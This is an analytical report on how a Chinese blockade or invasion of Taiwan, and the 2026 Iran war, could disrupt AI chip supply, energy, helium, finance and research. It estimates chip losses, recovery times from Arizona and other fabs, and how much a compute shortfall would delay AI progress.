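A blockade would stop deliveries but leave the fabs standing. It could cut off supply sooner than losing the fabs alone, because chips are also packaged in Taiwan. If only the fabs stopped, chips already in production would keep arriving for about 16 weeks. A complete blockade would trap most of those chips on the island. Only those that had already left for final assembly elsewhere would arrive, at most about eight weeks' worth. In the earlier example, with 30 million new H100-equivalents a year, fewer than 5 million would still arrive, instead of about 9 million.

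AI chips are small and valuable enough to travel by air, so a Chinese blockade would have to stop flights as well as ships to cut off the supply. The fabs could keep working for as long as their power and imported materials lasted. Chips finished during the blockade would pile up in warehouses and arrive together when it ended, so developers would get them late. If the fabs had to shut down, the chips they would have made in those months would be lost for good.

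China might also use a blockade to bargain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington could agree to loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, to end a crisis. China could gain more from such a deal than from an invasion, since TSMC's staff and suppliers would still be working.

Either side might destroy Taiwan's fabs, which would remove chipmaking capacity for years. According to the post, a shooting war would probably ruin much of Taiwan's chip industry. Harvard's Ash Center discusses a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal that proposed making the island worthless to an invader, partly by destroying TSMC's plants. The article argued that losing the plants would cripple China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war.

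Capturing the fabs intact might not help China much. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force," according to PC Gamer's *An invasion of Taiwan would shut down global chip production*. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but outside experts made similar arguments in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from the same year. Eric Breckenfeld, then at the Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that Taiwan's value lies in its engineers, who might refuse to work for an occupier. Engineers from equipment makers such as ASML work alongside TSMC's, and Breckenfeld doubted ASML would keep sending them.

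Hassan Khan, another guest, thought many Taiwanese engineers would find it hard to leave. An occupier could therefore keep some of the workforce and perhaps learn from it. But the fabs would also need spare parts and service from countries that had just cut off trade with China. For AI developers outside China, the capture of the fabs would have about the same effect as their destruction, at least until a peace settlement.

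### What Arizona can make

TSMC's campus in Phoenix is the main source of advanced chips that could survive the loss of Taiwan. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* lists the processes the first three fabs will use, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for moving in equipment. TSMC said in 2025 that the fourth fab would use the same processes as the third. Processes are named in nanometers (nm), with lower numbers for newer technology.

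| Fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| 2 | 3nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 3 | 2nm and its successor, A16 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| 4 | 2nm and A16 | Work began in March | No date |
| 5 | Not announced | Work began on December 4 | No date |

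The whole $265 billion plan covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) adds that TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas and has discussed using part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex. Neither would help in a war that began soon.

The first fab already makes a lot of chips. Apple expects more than 100 million from it in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. Patel and colleagues put Apple's phone processors at around 100 square millimeters and Nvidia's biggest dies (single pieces of silicon) at nearly 800. If TSMC used Apple's share of the wafers for Nvidia instead, the same area of silicon would give

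$$\frac{100 \text{ million} \times 100 \text{ mm}^2}{800 \text{ mm}^2} = 12.5 \text{ million dies}$$

Bigger dies waste more of each wafer and are more likely to contain a defect, so suppose half of them work. Nvidia joins two dies in each GB300-generation processor, so the fab could supply about 3 million processors a year. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would provide 7.5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the 30 million in the earlier example. Nobody would have to redesign the GB300 processors first, because the fab already makes them. Nvidia's new Rubin chips need the 3nm process and would have to wait for the second fab.

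This is a rough upper estimate, and it assumes that Arizona could run without Taiwan. Patel and colleagues report that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up in Arizona by late 2025, so the fab still relied on materials and engineering help from Asia. A single fault at a gas supplier's plant in Arizona ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. In a war, TSMC would quickly have to find new suppliers for whatever Taiwan had been sending.

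### Packaging, memory and TSMC's rivals

Packaging looks like a harder problem than wafers. Processors made in Arizona are shipped to Taiwan to be joined to their memory, and in a war they would be stuck in the United States until someone could do that work there. TSMC was seeking a permit for its first American packaging plant in January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). By December, neither the plant nor the agreement had ended the need to ship the processors to Taiwan.

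Intel is TSMC's main rival in advanced packaging and has been winning customers because TSMC can't meet demand. In an emergency, Intel would probably be the quickest alternative. But Nvidia and others design their current AI chips for TSMC's packaging method and would have to adapt and test them for Intel's. Chipmakers could build packaging lines faster than new fabs because packaging doesn't need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A few extra packaging plants outside Taiwan might therefore limit a war's damage to AI more than another fab would.

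Memory depends less on Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung could keep producing HBM if the war did not reach South Korea, though Micron has large factories in Taiwan. However, TSMC uses its 3nm process to make base dies, the chips at the bottom of HBM stacks (TrendForce, 2026). Memory makers that use these dies would need another supplier even if their own factories were safe.

Intel and Samsung are the only other companies that make leading-edge processors, and together they have less than 10% of the market. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in October 2025. Intel's and Samsung's fabs would be very useful, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains that a designer needs years to get a chip working on a new process. A designer that had prepared a version for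 Intel or Samsung before the war would be much better off than one that started afterwards.

AI companies use a small share of the world's advanced wafers, so a government could restore the supply of AI chips without replacing all of Taiwan's production. It could order surviving fabs to make AI chips before chips for phones and laptops. This is the main reason to expect the supply of AI chips to recover sooner than the rest of the industry.

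### China's own production

China makes AI chips without Taiwan, but it makes fewer of them and they are less powerful. The Huawei chips at Horinger average roughly 0.7 H100-equivalents each, so China would need more than three of them to match one Google TPUv7.

China discloses little about how many AI chips it makes, but its installed compute gives a rough upper limit. It has around 3 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and imports from earlier years. Even if China had made all of them in 2026, that would be a tenth of the 30 million in the earlier example.

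Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Chinese fabs struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because export controls keep them from getting the best lithography equipment. A shortage of chips has already slowed some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which had to delay a model.

A war over Taiwan would not necessarily reduce China's own chip production, since it would be hard to stop China's fabs without bombing them or cutting off their supplies. China may also be preparing to manage without TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using foreign factories for their advanced chips. If China lost access to Taiwan, it would lose relatively few AI chips that it still relies on.

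### How long replacement would take

Published estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip production range from 20 months to decades. They measure different things, and most don't include a calculation.

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other companies to catch up with TSMC | An unnamed report, cited in the Taiwan post |
| 2 to 3 years | Time to build one fab | TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei |
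| Not before 2030 | Meaningful American independence from Taiwan, in peacetime | Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's judgment |
| At least 10 years | How far behind others would be without Taiwan's engineers | Breckenfeld's spoken estimate |
| About 15 years | World chip production at "early 2000s levels" | A statement in ChinaTalk's introduction |
| Decades | Restoring advanced logic "from zero" | A statement by Patel and colleagues |

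The debate on the Taiwan post's forum uses the 20-month and 15-year figures side by side, but they seem to answer different questions. The post describes the 20-month figure as TSMC's technical lead over its competitors. A company could match TSMC's best process in that time and still have only a small fraction of its capacity. The post credits the 20-month figure only to "this report" and does not explain how it was calculated.

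Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad give the longer figure in their introduction to ChinaTalk's interview. They mention the time needed to build fabs and tools and to relearn engineering skills, but show no calculation. Their figure covers the whole chip industry and assumes that Taiwan's know-how is lost as well as its buildings.

The estimate that production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for 15 years is hard to believe if it refers to the number of chips. If Taiwan makes about 20% of the world's chips, losing it would leave about 80%. Production could fall to the early-2000s level only if the loss of Taiwanese materials also stopped many factories elsewhere. ChinaTalk says Taiwan monopolizes some of those materials, so a fall of more than 20% is possible, but it would last 15 years only if nobody found substitutes. The estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona and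 Intel's 18A process.

The estimate of decades is for rebuilding advanced production from nothing. That would apply if the war also destroyed the fabs in Arizona and South Korea, but not if it destroyed only Taiwan's.

TSMC's record in Arizona is a better guide. The company broke ground in 2021 and began mass production more than three years later, in late 2024. Once the machines are installed, preparing them for full production can take another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). More spending doesn't speed this up much. When TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, Wei expected the money to add almost nothing to production that year and only a little in 2027.

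A wartime government could save some time by waiving permits, which take about twice as long to get in the United States as in Taiwan. But if several countries started building fabs at once, they would all have to wait for the same lithography machines from ASML.

TSMC's Arizona project also had help that a wartime project might lack. The company used Taiwanese contractors and brought over a process that its engineers had already spent more than two years perfecting in Taiwan. The Arizona fab's early yield, the share of chips that worked, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, partly because the chips were small. TSMC had far more trouble with its first American fab, which it began in 1996 and needed four years to get running normally.

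About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, so losing them may matter more than losing the buildings. If thousands of engineers escaped, they could help expand TSMC's operations in Arizona and start new plants elsewhere. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade would be much more plausible if the engineers were dead, trapped or working for China.

A reasonable guess is that small numbers of AI chips would arrive within a year or two of the fabs' destruction, made from Arizona's wafers with improvised packaging. Deliveries would probably take at least four years to return to their prewar level, because surviving fabs would need new packaging and chips redesigned to suit it, and most of the missing capacity would have to come from plants that don't exist yet. After a short blockade, though, deliveries could recover within months.

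### The 2022 industry study

The chip industry has had a confidential estimate of the damage since 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, White House officials urged executives to study their dependence on Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to estimate what would happen if nobody could get chips from the island. Mickle obtained the report's findings.

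McKinsey expected American economic output to fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, about twice the decline in the 2008 recession. It expected China's to fall by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses would break down.

That seems to conflict with a figure in ChinaTalk's article, which quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that American companies held only five days' worth of chips. But Raimondo was describing the recent chip shortage, when companies had used up their stocks, and large technology companies may keep more than a typical manufacturer. Either way, AI developers could keep using the chips they already have, whereas a phone maker without new chips would have nothing to sell.

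The study has some weaknesses. Its sponsor's members stood to gain from the $50 billion in subsidies that Congress approved later that year. It also predates the AI boom, so it probably understates how much the American economy now depends on the most advanced chips. Later estimates are hard to compare with it because they assume different events. Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion and that China's economy would shrink by about 7% in the first year. According to Mickle, Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a conflict at more than $10 trillion.

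The warnings changed little at first. Executives told Mickle that American-made chips cost over 25% more, and a McKinsey partner said companies took comfort that their competitors would suffer too. Even after about $200 billion of spending on plants through 2030, the United States would have only about 10% of the world's chip production, about the same share as in 2020.

The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible." The two percentages measure different things, since Taiwan's factories serve the whole world. But the schedule for the Arizona plants makes the American target look very ambitious too.

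### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip industry is a "silicon shield" against attack. They argue that a war would deprive China of chips it needs and give the United States a strong reason to defend the island. Moving production abroad reduces the damage a war would do, but if they are right, it could also make war more likely.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Taiwan's silicon shield is already turning into a reason to attack. American export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose from a war, while the United States' lead in AI depends on those chips. An attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI as fabs in Arizona take over production, which could tempt China to act before those fabs are ready. Stratechery disagrees with supporters of the export controls and argues for keeping China dependent on Taiwan's chips.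 It would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and use TSMC's factories, so that Beijing would also suffer if the fabs were lost.

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that chips matter so much to Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before the AI boom, and if it meant to seize TSMC for the benefit of its own companies, it would hardly discourage them from using foreign factories. That discouragement also weakens Stratechery's proposal, since China can choose to become less dependent whatever Washington allows. The Stimson Center, which is more concerned about American support, argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield, but that the pressure to move production has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less.

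The choice depends partly on how much of a war's harm would come from lost chips. Let $p$ be the chance of war, $C$ the harm from losing Taiwan's chips and $H$ all the other harm, including deaths and the risk of nuclear war. The expected harm is

$$p\,(C + H)$$

Moving production lowers $C$ but not $H$. If the two were equal and new plants abroad cut $C$ by 30%, a war would do 15% less total harm. A rise in the chance of war from 10% to 12% would cancel that benefit. If $H$ is much larger than $C$, there is even more reason to be careful about weakening the shield.

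Little evidence suggests that moving production would raise the risk that much. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and they mention China's fragile economy and doubts about its army as reasons for it to wait. But if they are right about the shrinking window, the next few years would be the most dangerous, because China would have a reason to hurry while the United States would still be sending chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

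## Energy, materials, money and researchers in wartime

Fabs and data centers need fuel, industrial gases, loans and skilled people, and a war can cut off any of these without damaging a building. The war in Iran has tested some of this. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The conflict was still going on in late November, despite a ceasefire in April and a signed agreement in June.

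### Epoch AI's forecast in April

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. For each input, it assessed whether AI companies could pay enough to keep getting it.

About 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Losing that supply raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas, so their chipmakers faced higher power bills. American gas prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already at full capacity and couldn't ship more gas to foreign buyers.

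But electricity is a small part of a chipmaker's costs. TSMC used 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of 3.81 New Taiwan dollars (NT$), that comes to

$$25 \text{ billion kWh} \times \text{NT\$}3.81 \approx \text{NT\$}95 \text{ billion} \approx \$3 \text{ billion}$$

Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue that year. (With revenue of about $90 billion, it would be slightly over 3%, which makes no difference to the argument.) The share is so low because TSMC's chips sell for far more than they cost to make. Its operating profit is more than half of its revenue. If electricity takes 3% of revenue and profit is 50%, the price of power could rise to $k$ times its normal level before the profit disappeared, where

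$$0.03\,(k - 1) = 0.50, \qquad k \approx 18$$

TSMC could also pass some of the cost on to Nvidia, which has large profits. A physical shortage would be more dangerous than a high price because governments might ration power. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut power to other businesses before the fabs, and thought the United States might send gas if chip production were at risk.

Finished data centers also looked safe, because powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year and renting one out brings in more than $15,000. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable. Cloud companies have thinner margins than chipmakers, and a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could lead them to cancel some projects. The United States might eventually host that capacity instead.

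Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, and they consume roughly a quarter of the world's supply. The Gulf produces about a third of the world's helium, mainly as a by-product of Qatar's natural gas. If a war cut off the Gulf's helium, the remaining two-thirds would be more than enough for chipmakers, provided they could outbid hospitals, laboratories and other users and get it delivered.

Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect might be on investment. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, and the region's AI investments reportedly total $300 billion. Lower oil income could reduce this investment, and nervous investors might prefer safer assets. But the Gulf was putting only tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while the industry's total capital spending was heading for $1 trillion.

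The forecast was that the war would not seriously disrupt the growth of compute, even if the strait stayed closed for many months, unless the fighting escalated dramatically. Olson (2026) was more pessimistic, writing in *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* that Nvidia's chips were becoming harder to make in Taiwan and that its recent Middle East deals were in doubt.

### What had happened by late 2026

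The US-Iran war severely tested gas and helium supplies. Qatar exported 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October, down from nearly 6.2 million in February, according to UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most from Qatar*. Iranian strikes had also disabled 17% of Qatar's export capacity. Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that world LNG supply will fall by 3% in 2026, the largest drop on record.

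Taiwan's helium supply looked even more precarious. Its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, according to Jingyue Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). They quickly turned to the United States, whose share of these imports rose from under 4% in 2025 to almost 60% in the first half of 2026, Taiwan's United Daily News reports. The change was expensive because the price of helium for immediate delivery tripled, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*.

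Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production by the end of July, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plants shutting down (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). The helium shortage did reach some smaller companies. Polar Semiconductor, in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Helium had no viable substitute at scale, as an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's had warned Fortune (2026) in April, but chipmakers didn't need one as long as they could still buy helium.

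TSMC's sales kept growing. Its revenue was 50.9% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and 59.7% higher in October, according to ANI's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026). August, September and October were its three best months ever (黃, 2026, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*). Higher prices can also raise revenue, but a company short of power or helium would probably not have results like these. Memory chips were very scarce by then, and some cost ten times as much as a year before. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* attributes this to demand from AI data centers rather than to the war.

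Spending on data centers also grew. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In January, before the war, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of the increase probably covered higher memory prices rather than more computing. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, but Fitzgerald doesn't link the delay to the war.

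Gulf investment is harder to check because much of it is private. The UAE has reportedly put Stargate UAE under review since Iran threatened it, and Qatar's state energy company expected to lose about $20 billion a year. But by mid-October the Middle East's total oil exports had passed their prewar level, so most Gulf funds may have lost less income than Epoch AI feared. If the funds did cut back on AI, the hyperscalers' spending more than made up for it.

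AI models also kept improving. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out during the war. This is weaker evidence than chip production, because developers trained the 2026 models largely on hardware that they or their cloud providers had ordered before the war. The war may still have slowed AI a little, but the good figures that exist support Epoch AI's forecast.

### Why a larger war could go differently

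AI companies got through the war in Iran by paying more than other buyers. That works only if someone has the goods and can deliver them. Taiwan could replace Qatari helium with American helium because ships could still cross the Pacific. During a blockade, Taiwan could not buy enough helium or gas at any price, and its chipmakers could not rely on helium stocks for long. The containers that transport liquid helium keep it for only about 45 days, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. By switching suppliers, Taiwan has also become dependent on the United States, which would probably be on its side in a war with China but would have trouble reaching it.

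A larger war would probably disrupt many supplies at once. Data centers around the world use transformers from South Korea and Japan and copper refined in China, according to the Asia Group, a consultancy. None of those countries was at war in 2026. In a war between China and the United States, American data center builders would lose Chinese copper and might have to compete for transformers with arms factories and utilities repairing damaged power grids.

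The war in Iran is therefore good evidence that AI development can withstand expensive energy and the loss of one region's exports, but it is much less informative about a war in which the main chip producers can't trade at all.

### How war could cut off finance

Outbidding everyone else also takes money, and the biggest technology companies now spend more than their operations bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after capital spending.

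| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over. They now rely on reserves and outside money. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments don't appear as debt in their accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* explains that a separate company often borrows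 the money to build a data center, and the hyperscaler may then support that company with a lease or a guarantee.

War could make investors much less willing to provide this money. South Korea was not involved in the war in Iran, but its main share index fell almost 20% when the war broke out, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Investors were already nervous about AI in late 2026. In a November survey cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

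A fall in share prices hurts companies that need to sell new shares or persuade lenders that they will grow, though it doesn't reduce the cash they already have. SpaceX, for example, plans to increase its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, and in November it arranged $32 billion of debt to get chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on outside investors, so a market crash would threaten them long before it threatened Google.

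Higher interest rates alone might do less harm than one would expect, because companies pay off chips quickly. A borrower who repays a loan in equal amounts over $n$ years at interest rate $r$ pays this much a year for each dollar borrowed:

$$\frac{r}{1 - (1 + r)^{-n}}$$

If the interest rate rises from 6% to 9%, the yearly payment on chips financed over five years rises from 23.7 to 25.7 cents per dollar borrowed, an increase of about 8%. For a power station financed over 30 years, the payment rises from 7.3 to 9.7 cents, or 34%. Higher interest rates would therefore slow the construction of power supplies more than the purchase of chips.

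If lenders refused to lend, the largest companies could still spend a great deal. Five of them, including Oracle, spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. PYMNTS calculates that this was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, so operations brought in about $199 billion, enough to cover 86% of the spending. A major war would reduce that income too, since Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. But even if it fell by half, the five would have about $100 billion a quarter, nearly as much as they spent a year earlier.

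A financial crash by itself would therefore be more likely to slow AI than to halt it, though it might force OpenAI or Anthropic to sell itself to a richer company. In a war over Taiwan, a crash would matter even less, because there would be few new chips to buy. The harms from losing finance and losing chips overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

Governments at war would also need to borrow. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the AI industry already issues more debt in a year than most governments, including Britain's, and that the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up inflation and interest rates. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank of England thinks AI companies' borrowing could itself raise governments' borrowing costs. In a great-power war, a finance ministry might restrict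 AI companies' borrowing to leave more money for weapons.

Governments might take electricity from AI for the same reason. Based on Epoch AI's count of sites, American AI computing equipment draws very roughly 25 gigawatts, about 5% of the country's average demand. Switching it all off would do little for a nationwide shortage, but it could help a region where data centers and arms factories share an overloaded grid.

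### Conscription and researchers from abroad

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that armies would draft AI engineers. A draft seems unlikely to do much damage at the leading developers, because they employ so few researchers that conscripting them would add almost nothing to an army, and a government that valued AI would exempt them. Conscription could do more harm to chip production and construction, which need many technicians and electricians. If Taiwan called up its reservists, some of TSMC's engineers would probably be among them.

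Technology companies in Ukraine and Israel have coped fairly well with mobilization. Ukraine's IT exports rose slightly in 2022, to about $7.3 billion, then fell to about $6.4 billion in 2024, according to its central bank. Ukraine barred most men of military age from leaving the country, but it let companies it considered critical protect some staff from the draft. Most of these companies write software for foreign clients, so their employees could keep working anywhere with electricity and internet access.

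After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel called up around 300,000 reservists, including a substantial minority of its technology workers. Many returned to their jobs within months. Nvidia, which develops much of its networking equipment in Israel, continued to release new products during the war.

AI researchers can also work far from the chips they use, so these examples are encouraging. But companies in both countries could still sell to rich customers outside the war and use cloud services and hardware from abroad. American developers might have neither advantage in a war with China.

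American AI research also depends heavily on people from China, the likely opponent in such a war. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working in the United States, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Many have since become American citizens or permanent residents, but a wartime government might still bar some of them from sensitive work or refuse visas to their successors. Excluding even half of the Chinese-educated researchers would remove about a fifth of the US-based group, far more than a draft would probably take. China could gain if some of those excluded went home.

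### How World War I divided science

Researchers who keep their jobs can still lose contact with colleagues abroad. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures what happened when World War I split scientists between the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

During the First World War, scientists largely lost timely access to new research from the other side. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. The British journal *Nature* was also late, but only by weeks. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

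Iaria and colleagues combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from the scientists' home country. Citations of the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work, not that they refused to cite it for political reasons.

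To find the effect on scientists' own output, the study compares fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on work from the enemy camp much more than American biologists had. If $F$ is the average yearly output of scientists who relied on foreign work and $H$ that of scientists who relied on work from home, the effect is essentially

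$$(F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the second change removes disruption that affected both groups equally. The results imply that American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed that of the biologists. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less Nobel-nominated research, and fewer of the new terms they introduced went on to appear in patents. Scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest.

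The researchers checked several other explanations. Scientists who relied on foreign work did not die at a higher rate during the war, and the results held without chemists, who did the most weapons work. But the 30% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't show how much the war reduced science as a whole. It also covers both the fighting and the boycott.

To delay a paper by 500 days today, governments or companies would have to stop publishing or block access to what others published, because stopping the mail would not be enough. Leading American developers already reveal little about how they train their models, so Chinese researchers would lose less from new secrecy than German scientists did in 1914. They would lose more from being cut off from American models, whose output some Chinese companies have used for training. American developers would lose access to the methods and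 models that Chinese companies now publish openly. If the pattern of World War I held, the side that had relied more on the other's work would slow more, which suggests that China would suffer more than the United States. The separation could also outlast the fighting. German journals were still arriving at Harvard about 100 days late in 1923, nearly five years after the armistice.

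## How much time a loss of computing power costs

A war that wrecked data centers or cut off chip deliveries would leave developers with less compute than they had planned on. How much this delayed the next models would depend on how fast compute had been growing and how strongly AI progress responds to it. Analysts can measure the growth fairly well, but they disagree about the response, and therefore about whether a frozen stock of chips would nearly halt progress or only delay it moderately.

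### From lost chips to lost months

At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that both the AI Index and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* report, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months. If a war destroys a fraction $f$ of the stock and the rest then grows at the old rate, the stock reaches every later size behind schedule by

$$D = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)}{\ln 3.3} \text{ months}$$

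Losing half the stock of computing power would delay frontier AI development by about 7 months, and losing 90% would delay it by about 23. Losing the five largest American campuses, which hold about 18% of the country's AI compute, would delay American developers by about 2 months.

These delays apply if deliveries shrink in proportion to the stock, so that a country that loses half its chips also gets half the new ones it expected. That could happen if companies lost the revenue that pays for chips or had nowhere to install them. If the fabs kept delivering the planned number, the gap would mostly close. A country that started with 20 million H100-equivalents and lost half would have 56 million a year later instead of 66 million, putting it less than 2 months behind. Even after a 90% loss, it would be about 3 months behind.

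Growth may also be slower now. Epoch AI finds that recent quarterly additions to computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew only that fast, losing half of it would set it back 9 months, and losing 90% would set it back 30 months.

If deliveries stopped completely, the stock of chips would fall one month further behind schedule every month. But AI progress wouldn't necessarily fall behind as fast, because developers could keep using the chips they had.

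### If progress follows the growth of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed method for estimating how long a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years.

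Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the compute used for training and $E$ the compute used for experiments. $A$ stands for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling $A$ is worth as much as doubling the training compute. Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, $AC$. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new improvements become to find as $A$ rises. The number of researchers doesn't appear, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are what limits progress. That assumption rules out AI rapidly improving itself on a fixed set of chips.

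If $E$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ settles into growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. Since both compute and time horizon have grown at steady rates, they infer that $Y$ is proportional to some power $\gamma$ of effective compute. It follows that

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

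By this rule, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and if compute stops growing, so does the time horizon.

They tested the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models trained with similar methods but very different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times as much compute gave a time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long.

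The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same data, which left the large models with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the fit to 95%. The test covers only two families, and most of its time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. It also tests only the first equation, so it provides no evidence that experiments are what limits algorithmic progress.

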